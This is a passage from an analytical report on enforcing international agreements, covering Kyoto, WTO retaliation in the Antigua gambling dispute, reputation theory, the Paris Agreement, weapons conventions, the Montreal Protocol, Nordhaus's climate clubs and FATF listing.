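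The penalty was also slow. In *What would be the consequences of not meeting Kyoto carbon targets?* (2014), Poplawski-Stephens explains that governments would submit their 2012 figures in April 2014 and that the expert review could take up to a year. A country that began to overshoot in 2008 might therefore face no formal finding until 2015. With the payoffs in the fishing example and one-year periods, a seven-year delay would require a discount factor of at least 0.91. Keohane's remedy would not have helped much, since annual reports showed the excess long before anyone could act on it.

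Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were 17% above it, according to DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011). On 12 December 2011, the environment minister, Peter Kent, told the House of Commons that "we are invoking our legal right to formally withdraw from Kyoto", as recorded by the IISD (2011), a Canadian research institute. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before Kyoto's first commitment period ended.

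Kent put the cost of staying at about C$14 billion. Curry and McCarthy (2011) reported in *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* that Canada would have had to spend this on carbon credits from abroad to comply. DW described a similar sum as penalties, but Kyoto had no fines. Canada could have chosen not to buy credits and accepted a declaration of breach. The deduction would then have come from its allowance for the second period, but Canada, Japan and Russia had already refused new commitments (Mail & Guardian, *Canada pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*, 2011), so Canada would have had no allowance to deduct from. Even for countries that did accept new caps, the amendment containing them entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

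Canada's decision to leave suggests that it saw some disadvantage in a formal finding of breach, even without a usable penalty. But the other parties could do little about its emissions. Raising their own in retaliation would have harmed all of them and hardly punished Canada. China's foreign ministry called the withdrawal "regrettable". Kent justified it by pointing out that the protocol did not cover the United States or China, the two largest emitters, so Canada was also refusing to limit its emissions while others did not limit theirs.

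Other governments were on course to comply without facing a credible penalty. Poplawski-Stephens reports that the fifteen states sharing the European Union's joint target were heading for an average cut of 12.2%, well beyond the 8% they had promised. But she attributes the cuts in industries covered by the EU's emissions trading system mainly to the recession.

### Retaliation in trade

Trade is better suited to reciprocity than climate is because a state can aim its response at one partner. For example, it can raise tariffs on American goods without raising them on anyone else's. Barrett considers this the essential difference between enforcing trade and climate agreements.

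The World Trade Organization (WTO) builds on this advantage. A member that believes another has broken the rules can bring a complaint before a panel. If the panel agrees and the offender does not change its conduct, the complainant may ask for permission to suspend trade concessions of equivalent value. The WTO decides whether a breach occurred and how large a response is lawful, which limits the risk that retaliation will escalate. It collects no fines and imposes no tariffs itself, so the injured member must retaliate on its own behalf.

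Barrett's example of success is a dispute over steel. The United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the European Union won a case against them. The EU then listed American products that it would subject to tariffs in December 2003 if the steel tariffs remained. The list included citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the presidential election less than a year later. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline, so the EU never imposed its own.

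Even so, the United States had kept its illegal tariffs for more than a year. Barrett suspects that the long delay before retaliation helps to explain why it imposed them at all, as the repeated-game condition would predict. A retaliatory tariff also raises prices for buyers in the country that imposes it, so Barrett goes too far when he claims that this kind of retaliation harms only the target. In his earlier article, he accepted that trade sanctions can hurt both sides. The EU could bear that cost, and American exporters cared about its market.

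### Antigua's unused award

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, won under the same rules but gained almost nothing. Its online gambling industry served American customers, and the United States was prosecuting foreign suppliers. In 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO that this broke an American commitment to open its market for recreational services. The WTO ruled in Antigua's favour, but the United States still did not open its market to Antigua's gambling companies.

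The two governments then disagreed about how much retaliation would be fair. In June 2007, according to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, Antigua asked for permission to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion, based on a consultant's estimate of its lost gambling revenue. InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S* reported that the United States put the loss at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year, about 0.6% of what Antigua had requested.

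Ordinary trade retaliation was useless to Antigua. The Jamaica Observer (2016) put Antigua's annual output at about $1 billion and that of the United States at $17,947 billion. Tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans, and few American exporters would have noticed. The award was equal to about 2% of Antigua's economy and roughly one ten-thousandth of 1% of America's. Since the WTO ties retaliation to the complainant's loss, a small country can usually inflict only a small loss, however much the offender gains from the breach.

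The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to retaliate in a different field, by suspending protection of American intellectual property up to the value of the award. It could, for example, permit the sale of American films, music and software without payment to the copyright owners. This seemed a promising option for a small state because it would cost Antigua's consumers nothing and threatened industries with influence in Washington. Raja reports in *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute* that WTO members gave formal authorisation on 28 January 2013, almost ten years after the original complaint.

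Antigua has hardly used this right. The Jamaica Observer (2025) noted that such a scheme could be difficult and costly to run. Other countries would still protect the same copyrights, so Antigua could sell mainly at home. To reach $21 million a year there, it would have to sell every inhabitant more than $210 worth of unlicensed American works annually. Antigua also depends on the United States in many ways. In January 2025 Lionel Hurst, chief of staff to the prime minister, called it "still our most important trading partner" and said Antigua would continue to cultivate the relationship.

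Settlement talks have produced no payment. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reported that Antigua was claiming about $200 million and that the United States had offered about $2 million. The following year, the American ambassador to the WTO accused Antigua of "extreme demands" and said that WTO rules made no provision for monetary payments. He had a point about the rules, because the award permits Antigua to retaliate but does not order the United States to pay. By August 2026, the Amsterdam News put the unpaid total at nearly $400 million, or roughly $21 million for each year since 2007, and reported that American officials regarded the matter as closed.

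The United States has accepted some damage to its standing. At a WTO meeting in December 2023, St Vincent and the Grenadines, speaking for a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, said that non-compliance by the world's largest economy undermined the system. Antigua News (2023) reports that Bangladesh, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa also urged a settlement. None of them could retaliate on Antigua's behalf, since the WTO gives that right only to a member that has brought the complaint. The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) explains that a losing state can block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to function since 2019. A small country starting the same case now might therefore not get as far as Antigua did.

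## How reputation, reporting and domestic pressure hold states to promises

Antigua could not retaliate in a way that hurt the United States, but the American refusal to comply was public, and any government that later negotiated with the United States could take it into account. A state that breaks a promise may therefore be worse off in its dealings with countries that the breach never harmed. Reputation is attractive to groups with few other threats to make because it can have this effect without anyone imposing a tariff.

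### What a breach does to later bargains

The American legal scholar Andrew Guzman set out the theory at length in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states are selfish and have no wish to obey the law for its own sake. In Thompson's summary, they may still comply because they fear that others will punish them or stop cooperating, or because they need to look trustworthy to find partners later. Guzman defines a state's reputation for compliance as a judgement, based on its past response to legal obligations, that others use to predict its conduct. A government with a good record gets more in return for its promises. If it breaks one, partners offer less in return, demand safeguards or refuse to deal with it.

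Suppose a state's promise is worth 100 to each partner if the state keeps it. A partner that sees a 90% chance of this will offer concessions worth up to 90 in return. If a breach lowers the estimate to 70%, the partner will offer at most 70. A state that expects to make five more such agreements could lose up to 20 on each, or 100 in total, so it should not break its word for a one-off gain of 60.

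The theory is hard to test because scholars can attribute compliance to a state's concern for its reputation and explain noncompliance by saying that the reputational cost was too small. The legal scholar Brewster objects that reputation then becomes an "error term" that makes such theories "invariably correct".

Accused governments also try to influence what others conclude. Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel, describe a sequence borrowed from corporate public relations and criminal defence. The government first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident. It then plays down the violation, or promises again to follow the rules, so that its audience will not expect another. If the audience believes the government, the breach harms it much less than Guzman's theory suggests.

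### One state, several reputations

The same state often keeps some agreements reliably and others badly. If every breach damaged all its relationships, it would hardly ever break any. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, attribute this uneven record to changes in how hard each agreement is to keep. A mild recession might make it harder for a government to repay its loans but have little effect on whether it obeys a pesticide agreement. After a breach, other governments should therefore trust the state less only on agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke.

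Downs and Jones take most of their examples from the United States. It fell behind on its dues to the United Nations while paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation planned according to how it had paid them. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, a policy maker lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone felt a need to call Germany to reassure it, because no German official would have thought the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. NATO's members stayed united against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade.

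If only one of the five future agreements in the numerical example resembles the broken one, the state loses 20 instead of 100 by breaching, so the gain of 60 is worth taking.

Downs and Jones conclude that reputation protects a state's important partners better than its minor ones. In trade or an alliance, a state can cheat one partner and treat the rest properly. If it cheats a partner it values highly, everyone it values less has reason to worry, but the important partners learn very little when it cheats a minor one. The European Union can infer almost nothing about its own trade with the United States from the American treatment of Antigua. Other small countries can infer a good deal, but they have little to withhold in response. Small states also tend to suffer more for their own breaches.

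A breach of an agreement on a public good affects every party, so the relative importance of the partners matters much less. How much the offender values the agreement matters most. Downs and Jones expect reputation to help most in trade and security, where the same shocks affect many agreements, and least in environmental protection and human rights. They base these predictions on a theory and a handful of cases and do not test them statistically.

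They also distinguish the loss of reputation from coercion, although both can lead a government to cut back cooperation. A government that doubts another's reliability will cut back where the next breach would hurt it, while one trying to coerce another will cut back where doing so hurts the offender, as when the United States threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO over human rights. Coercion requires leverage, so a weak group can't count on it.

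Some statistical evidence comes from states that leave treaties. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) uses the United Nations' register of 2,579 multilateral treaties to study 222 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when a state was the first to leave one. It compares how often the treaty's remaining members and other states ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. In the seven years afterward, remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it, while non-members showed no significant change.

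That second finding fits poorly with Guzman's account, because withdrawal is public and outsiders could draw the same lesson as members. Schmidt's explanation is that members directly experience the broken commitment and the harm it causes. His results fit Downs and Jones somewhat better, since the damage spread into other fields only after exits from security and economic treaties. The data are limited for the present question because leaving a treaty is usually lawful, and a secret breach might provoke a stronger reaction. A count of ratifications also does not show whether partners demanded better terms in the agreements they did make.

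An effect of 7.9% may deter a government that stands to gain little from leaving, but it is small compared with a major strategic gain. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train AI, agreed by China and the NATO members, under which no party could halt another's development. He concludes that states would comply mainly to avoid the damage a violation would do to their reputations. He adds that this damage is greater if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain.

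### Ratification and domestic politics

Governments have little leverage to enforce human rights treaties against each other. No government would mistreat its own citizens to punish another government for doing the same, and few will sacrifice much to protect foreigners. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) argues that scholars should look for enforcement within states rather than between them, because the people a treaty protects can enforce it at home.

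Ratification can start this process in the legislature, because an executive that has ratified a treaty has reason to propose laws to carry it out. Legislators must then take a position on a subject they might otherwise have left alone. Lawyers can cite the treaty, or the statute based on it, in court. Campaigners can point to the government's precise public promise, which may persuade more people that a protest or lawsuit is worth the risk. Swaine (2012) describes this last step as affecting both what people demand and how easily they can get it, because the government has already committed itself.

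People organise when they value a right and have some chance of winning it. Citizens of stable democracies can press their government but already enjoy most of the rights in question, while citizens of stable autocracies have every reason to demand rights but almost no prospect of winning them. Simmons therefore expects treaties to matter most in the many countries between these extremes, especially those whose political system is changing. A treaty can also outlast the government that ratified it. Augusto Pinochet's regime in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and later governments used it to hold him to account.

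Her statistical tests and case studies broadly support this. On average, ratification was followed by improvements in civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and protection from torture, above all in the middle group of countries. But Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reports that among stable autocracies between 1985 and 1996, those that had ratified the torture convention scored about 0.4 of a point worse on a five-point scale than those that had not.

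Later research has examined individual steps in this process. Simmons cites Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink, who found that specific treaty commitments were associated with many more human rights cases in domestic courts, and Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink, who linked such cases to better practices. Simmons and two colleagues also compared 549 national constitutions with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. After ratifying the treaty, countries wrote constitutions much closer to its text than their earlier ones, and the change was larger than in countries that did not ratify.

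She also ran an experiment on whether the public cares about legal commitments. She asked students, academics and conference participants in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made intelligence harder to collect. Half of them also read that the torture convention, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. This information raised the share answering "yes" from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. However, the respondents were unusually well informed, and agreeing with a rule in a survey is much easier than voting against a government that breaks it.

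The main challenge to Simmons is whether treaties cause the improvements she finds. *Beth Simmons's realism*, a largely favourable review in *Humanity*, notes that she can only assert correlation. A country that is becoming freer may ratify treaties and improve its conduct for the same underlying reason, which is the selection problem again. The law professor Eric Posner adds that she examined only a handful of provisions, and that governments may be less likely to obey provisions whose results are hard to measure. Others ask why a country that wants better protection needs a treaty when it could change its own law. Simmons answers that treaties and domestic law reinforce each other, since people who lose in one forum can try another.

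With Richard Nielsen, she also looked for evidence that governments ratify human rights treaties to win favours from abroad. Ratification brought no detectable increase in aid or investment, and the US State Department never mentioned it in 3,625 daily briefings. Outside inducements are therefore unlikely to have caused the improvements. The findings also suggest that a state gains little reputation abroad by joining a human rights treaty, much as Downs and Jones would predict.

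Domestic pressure is attractive to a group without leverage because the members don't have to punish anyone. But it depends on independent courts and a free press, which the group can't supply to a country that lacks them. It also depends on people knowing that they have lost something and caring enough to object. A prisoner knows that guards have tortured him, but few citizens would notice their government breaking a rule on pathogens or missile tests.

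### Pledge and review in the Paris Agreement

After Kyoto's penalties failed, governments tried to build a climate treaty that relied on publicity. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

1. Each party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. The party must pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving its pledge, but it has no legal duty to succeed.
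2. Every two years, each party reports its emissions and its progress. The first reports were due by the end of 2024, though the poorest countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.
3. Technical experts review the report, and other governments can then question the party about it in an open session.
4. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which should inform the next round of pledges. They completed the first in December 2023.
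5. A committee of twelve experts can act on its own initiative if a party fails to submit a pledge or a required report. It may offer advice, recommend an action plan or publish a finding of fact. Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and it can't rule that a pledge was too weak or that a party missed its target.

The Paris Agreement's binding duties are therefore mainly procedural. The agreement helps others discover a failure sooner but provides no response to it. Its designers left the response to voters, campaigners and other governments.

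Most governments failed to meet even their procedural duty to submit pledges for 2035 on time. The deadline was 10 February 2025, and fewer than 20 of the 195 parties met it. The number of parties that had submitted pledges rose to 64 by the end of September and to more than 110, a majority, by the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, that November. Many governments submitted over half a year late and faced no penalty.

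The pledges fell well short of the temperature goals. China, the largest emitter, promised its first absolute cut in emissions, of 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that global emissions in 2035 would have to be 35% below their 2019 level to limit warming to 2°C, and 55% below to limit it to 1.5°C. Keeping every pledge would cut them by about 15%. The programme projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments kept all their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies they had adopted.

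When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections of warming were higher, at about 3 to 3.5°C. The agreement may account for some of the improvement, but solar power and batteries also became far cheaper. The two influences are hard to separate because cheaper technology makes it easier for states both to make pledges and to keep them.

The Paris Agreement's procedure can do little about a government that has changed its mind, as the second American withdrawal shows. The United States first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. In December 2024 the Biden administration pledged to cut emissions to 61–66% below their 2005 level by 2035. Donald Trump ordered a new withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. The agreement permits withdrawal on a year's notice, and the American exit took effect on 27 January 2026. The UN Environment Programme calculated that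 this exit alone would add about 0.1°C to its projection of global warming.

Trump also decided to leave the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, called this expected but disappointing, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. Sikkink, drawing on Schmidt's research, warns that other countries may be less willing to join future treaties with the United States. But if the pattern Schmidt found still holds, leaving environmental treaties mostly damages later environmental cooperation, which an administration leaving the climate convention presumably values little.

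### How the G7's compliance scores work

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded the G7's non-binding promises for decades. It selects a sample of the commitments in each summit's declarations, usually around twenty of many more, and checks what each member did about them before the next summit. Members score +1 for full or nearly full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it.

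The group averages these scores and converts them to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. Over the group's history, members have averaged roughly 75%. A member can score 75% after fully keeping only half its promises. If it fully kept two commitments and partly kept two others, its average would be +0.5, which converts to 75%. A member that only made a start on each commitment would score 50%.

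The method also rewards action more than results, so a government that announces funding or passes a law can score well before anyone knows whether the policy works. The average also depends on which commitments are chosen and how they are worded, since a promise to "support efforts" is easy to keep. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a different method to grade economic undertakings from the summits of 1975 to 1989 and found an average of about 0.32, where 1 meant complete fulfilment. Neither figure measures whether the summits influenced what members did. The Toronto scores are most useful for comparing members or subjects graded in the same way, and they give journalists and opposition politicians something specific to ask about.

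### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

Reputation and domestic pressure can work on climate pledges because the pledges are visible, but they cannot restrain a secret weapons programme until someone exposes it. Comparing two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapons gives a rough sense of what inspection adds.

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 without inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Since 1987 the parties have also been supposed to exchange information every year about relevant laboratories and outbreaks, but many have not.

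The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that held its official texts. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the facility, but they could not inspect the site and did not file a formal complaint with the Security Council. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

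That was 17 years after the convention took effect. With the payoffs in the earlier fishing example, restraint would be worthwhile under such a delay only if the discount factor were at least 0.96. Negotiators later spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. They had some reason to doubt that inspections would work, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens for weapons, and a state needs only a small amount to start again.

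The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit industrial plants to check that nobody is diverting chemicals into weapons. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. It is uncertain how much the convention changed what states did, since the largest holders, Russia and the United States, had already decided they could do without these weapons.

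Syria was a harder test, and it took the threat of force to make it accept inspectors. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its chemical arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors made it possible for an international operation to count the chemicals and remove them by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. Other countries destroyed most of them under OPCW supervision.

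OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria kept changing its account. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed scores of people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW attributed it to the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that November. The convention's members responded in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its new team found that the Syrian air force had carried out a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April of that year.

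These findings made Syria's denials much less credible, but they gave the OPCW no way to stop further attacks. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. With Russia protecting Syria in the Security Council, the UN imposed no sanctions. Bashar al-Assad's government fell to rebels in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites beyond those Assad had declared might have been part of the programme.

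## How exclusion from trade and finance gives a group leverage

The OPCW's members could expose Syria's attacks and suspend its vote, but they controlled little else that Assad's government wanted. A group has more influence if its members control access to a market, a technology or the banking system. They can reserve that access for one another, or penalise outsiders together. Several states may then be able to change an outsider's choice jointly, even if none of them could do so alone.

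### How a shared penalty reaches a tipping point

In the earlier example, an emissions agreement among ten states stalled at three members. A state that joins loses 2.5 by limiting its emissions and gains 1 from its own restraint, so joining leaves it 1.5 worse off. If every member restricts trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.4 from each member's restrictions, then three members can't induce it to join because it loses only 1.2 by staying out. Once there are four members, it loses 1.6 by staying out and would rather join.

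With k other members, a state gets k − 0.4k by staying out and (k + 1) − 2.5 by joining. Joining is better when

**0.4k > 1.5,**

and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is 4.

A treaty with five members therefore holds. Each member gets 2.5, and would get 2.4 if it left and faced penalties from the other four. The remaining states also have reason to join, because an outsider gets 3 by staying out of a five-member treaty and 3.5 by joining it. The advantage of joining grows with each new member. Once all ten states have joined, each gets 7.5, and a state that left would get 5.4.

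Below five members, the penalty is too weak to attract new ones. The group of three can still survive, but no other state wants to join because a fourth would get 1.5 as a member and 1.8 as an outsider.

A minimum participation clause can get the group past this point. Suppose the emission limits and penalties apply only once five states have ratified. The first four take no risk, because they have no obligations until a fifth joins. The fifth gets 2.5 if it ratifies and nothing if the treaty never takes effect. It has no reason to wait for another state to go first, because it would then want to join the other five anyway. Unlike the clause requiring all ten states, this one doesn't depend on an implausible threat.

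A benefit reserved for members has the same tipping point. If every member gave each of the others something worth 0.4, such as access to a technology, joining would be worthwhile once four others had joined. Outsiders would have less reason to complain, since they would be no worse off than before.

So far the penalties have not hurt the states that impose them, but stopping trade usually hurts both sides. Teaching slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe a model that Barrett published in 2016, in which members lose something for every outsider they refuse to trade with. If that loss is also 0.4, each member of a five-state treaty loses 2 by penalising the five outsiders and is left with 0.5. A member that left would get 2.4, so the treaty collapses. With this loss included, a state benefits from joining only once seven others are members.

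| Other members | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining if penalties are free to impose | Payoff from joining if they cost the sender 0.4 per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Retaliation by outsiders would raise the threshold in the same way. Penalties that also hurt the members imposing them are least credible when the group is small, because five members could each recover 2 by quietly dropping them. They become more credible as outsiders join. Nine members facing a single outsider would together give up 3.6 to take 3.6 from it, far less than they would lose by abandoning the whole agreement.

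In these figures, every outsider is equally exposed. But a large, self-sufficient state might lose only 0.1 from each member's penalty. Even if all the other nine penalised it, it would lose 0.9 and still prefer to stay out.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty built on this principle. It limited the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Under Article 4 of the 1987 text, parties had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They then had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products too. Later amendments required every party to stop exporting the original group of chemicals to non-parties from 1993.

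The ban reduced leakage, in which production moves to countries outside an agreement and undoes the members' cuts. It also made staying out more expensive as membership grew, because non-members had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell goods that contained them.

Article 4, as amended, also closed two gaps. A state that had joined the original treaty but refused later controls on a particular chemical counted as a non-party for that chemical, so the parties could threaten exclusion again each time they tightened the rules. And the parties could exempt a state that stayed out from most of the trade bans if it showed that it met the limits. The parties were therefore penalising conduct more than failure to sign.

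Article 16, the minimum participation clause, required at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Eleven small states could not have brought the protocol into force, so governments that ratified early knew they would not have to act without most of the major consumers. The protocol met these conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

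Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, since they used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol gave those with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a fund, financed by industrialised countries, to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had stayed out of the original treaty, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

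By 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 163 ratifications of the Montreal Protocol. It described the protocol's trade restrictions as novel, but also credited the financing, the compliance procedure and the arrangements for tightening controls as the science developed. The legal and political scholar Elizabeth DeSombre also stresses how the process adapted to new evidence. Barrett gives the trade ban more weight. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he contrasts the protocol with the Paris Agreement, which does not assure countries that others will do their share.

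The timing suggests that the trade ban is not the whole explanation. The large consumers that brought the protocol into force ratified it a year before any import ban applied, and the ban would close their markets to others. They had their own reasons to act. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By those figures, the country would have come out far ahead even if it alone had cut CFCs. In the terms of the ten-state example, a state that gains more from its own restraint than the restraint costs has no temptation to free ride.

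American chemical companies also came to favour a treaty. They expected their government to regulate CFCs even without one and wanted European competitors to face the same limits. DuPont, the largest producer, was well placed to sell substitutes.

The trade ban probably mattered more to countries that joined later and depended on exports. Scholars often cite South Korea, which joined in 1992 and sold cars and appliances to members. The ban is a less convincing explanation for China and India, which had home markets large enough to support their own producers and held out until money was available. Statistical studies can't easily separate these influences, because nearly every country joined, leaving few outsiders to penalise. The record fits an account in which self-interest created the core group, and trade pressure and payments then brought in different kinds of outsider. Another group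 could copy the protocol's trade ban, but it would lack a similar core if its strongest potential member had no interest in acting.

The parties used a similar design in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many products. The amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect, but its ban on trade with non-parties needed 70 and could not begin before 2033. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, by Barrett and his co-authors, argues that this structure made ratification worthwhile for every country, and cites the bipartisan support it won in the US Senate. American manufacturers of newer refrigerants had also lobbied for ratification, so it is again unclear how much the amendment's design influenced the vote.

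### Nordhaus's climate club

Few governments would gain from cutting carbon dioxide emissions on their own, and almost every industry produces them. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) therefore proposed that members of a club charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members, regardless of the products' carbon content. Members would agree on a minimum domestic price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, for example $25, which each could reach through a carbon tax, a market in emission permits or both.

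Nordhaus thinks a tariff based on carbon content would persuade few countries to join a climate club, even though it sounds fairer than a uniform tariff. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a carbon tariff would apply to almost none of that electricity. The penalty from a uniform tariff depends on how much a country trades, rather than on the carbon content of its exports.

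Nordhaus tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 regions. It calculates the costs of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effects of tariffs, then searches for a coalition that no set of regions would gain by changing. He ran it for 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the carbon prices. When he started the model with Kyoto's original coalition and no penalties, that coalition dissolved in every simulation.

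| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation at low tariff rates |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation at low tariff rates |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gain at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest tariff rates |

The club struggles to sustain a high carbon price, because the cost of membership rises steeply with that price while the tariff stays the same. At a carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than join. This leaves the club small, which also weakens its penalty. With a medium tariff, a target of $100 produces a lower global average carbon price than a target of $50.

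Tariffs also lead some regions to join more often than others. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff above zero, Canada joined in 88%, the European Union in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53%, and South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, in 45%.

In one case, Nordhaus considers whether the United States would gain by joining a group of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 and a 4% tariff. The United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside the group, but without the tariff it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside.

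Most of that reversal comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by charging the tariff on countries still outside. A large importer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive, so a small tariff may benefit it overall. This is how Nordhaus avoids penalties that hurt the states imposing them. But the gain shrinks as outsiders join, and the estimate assumes that none of them retaliates. Without this gain, the United States would still prefer membership, but by only $7.4 billion, so retaliation that cost it more than that would reverse the decision.

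Nordhaus proposes preventing retaliation by amending international trade law to permit the club's tariff and prohibit any response to it. That would be very hard because WTO members promise one another equal tariff treatment, and an amendment to that promise takes effect only when every member accepts it. The club would therefore need the consent of the countries it intended to penalise. If it went ahead without their consent, they could bring WTO complaints or retaliate directly. Barrett warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and he preferred separate agreements on individual gases.

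The model also assumes that governments maximise national income, which leaves out ideology and lobbying. Nordhaus calls his results an extended example, not a specific proposal, and warns that tying climate policy to tariffs could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. Governments have so far been cautious. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it imposes no tariff on outsiders. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon content of steel, cement and some other goods. Nordhaus rejected this method as a way to increase participation.

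A group of smaller economies would find his design harder to use. They have little influence over world prices, so their tariffs would fall mainly on their own buyers, and they would need closer to eight of the ten states than five to succeed.

### How a list moves money

Governments do not have to carry out every form of financial exclusion themselves. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The FATF writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. No treaty makes these standards binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, mostly through regional bodies that work with the FATF.

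Officials from other governments examine a country's laws and how well they work, and publish a report with grades. A country with serious failings normally gets time to correct them. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and places it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The FATF removes the country from the list after inspectors confirm that it has carried out the plan. The FATF also keeps a blacklist of countries that have worse failings and do not cooperate. In February 2021 the blacklist contained Iran and North Korea, and nineteen countries were on the grey list. The FATF added Myanmar to the blacklist in 2022.

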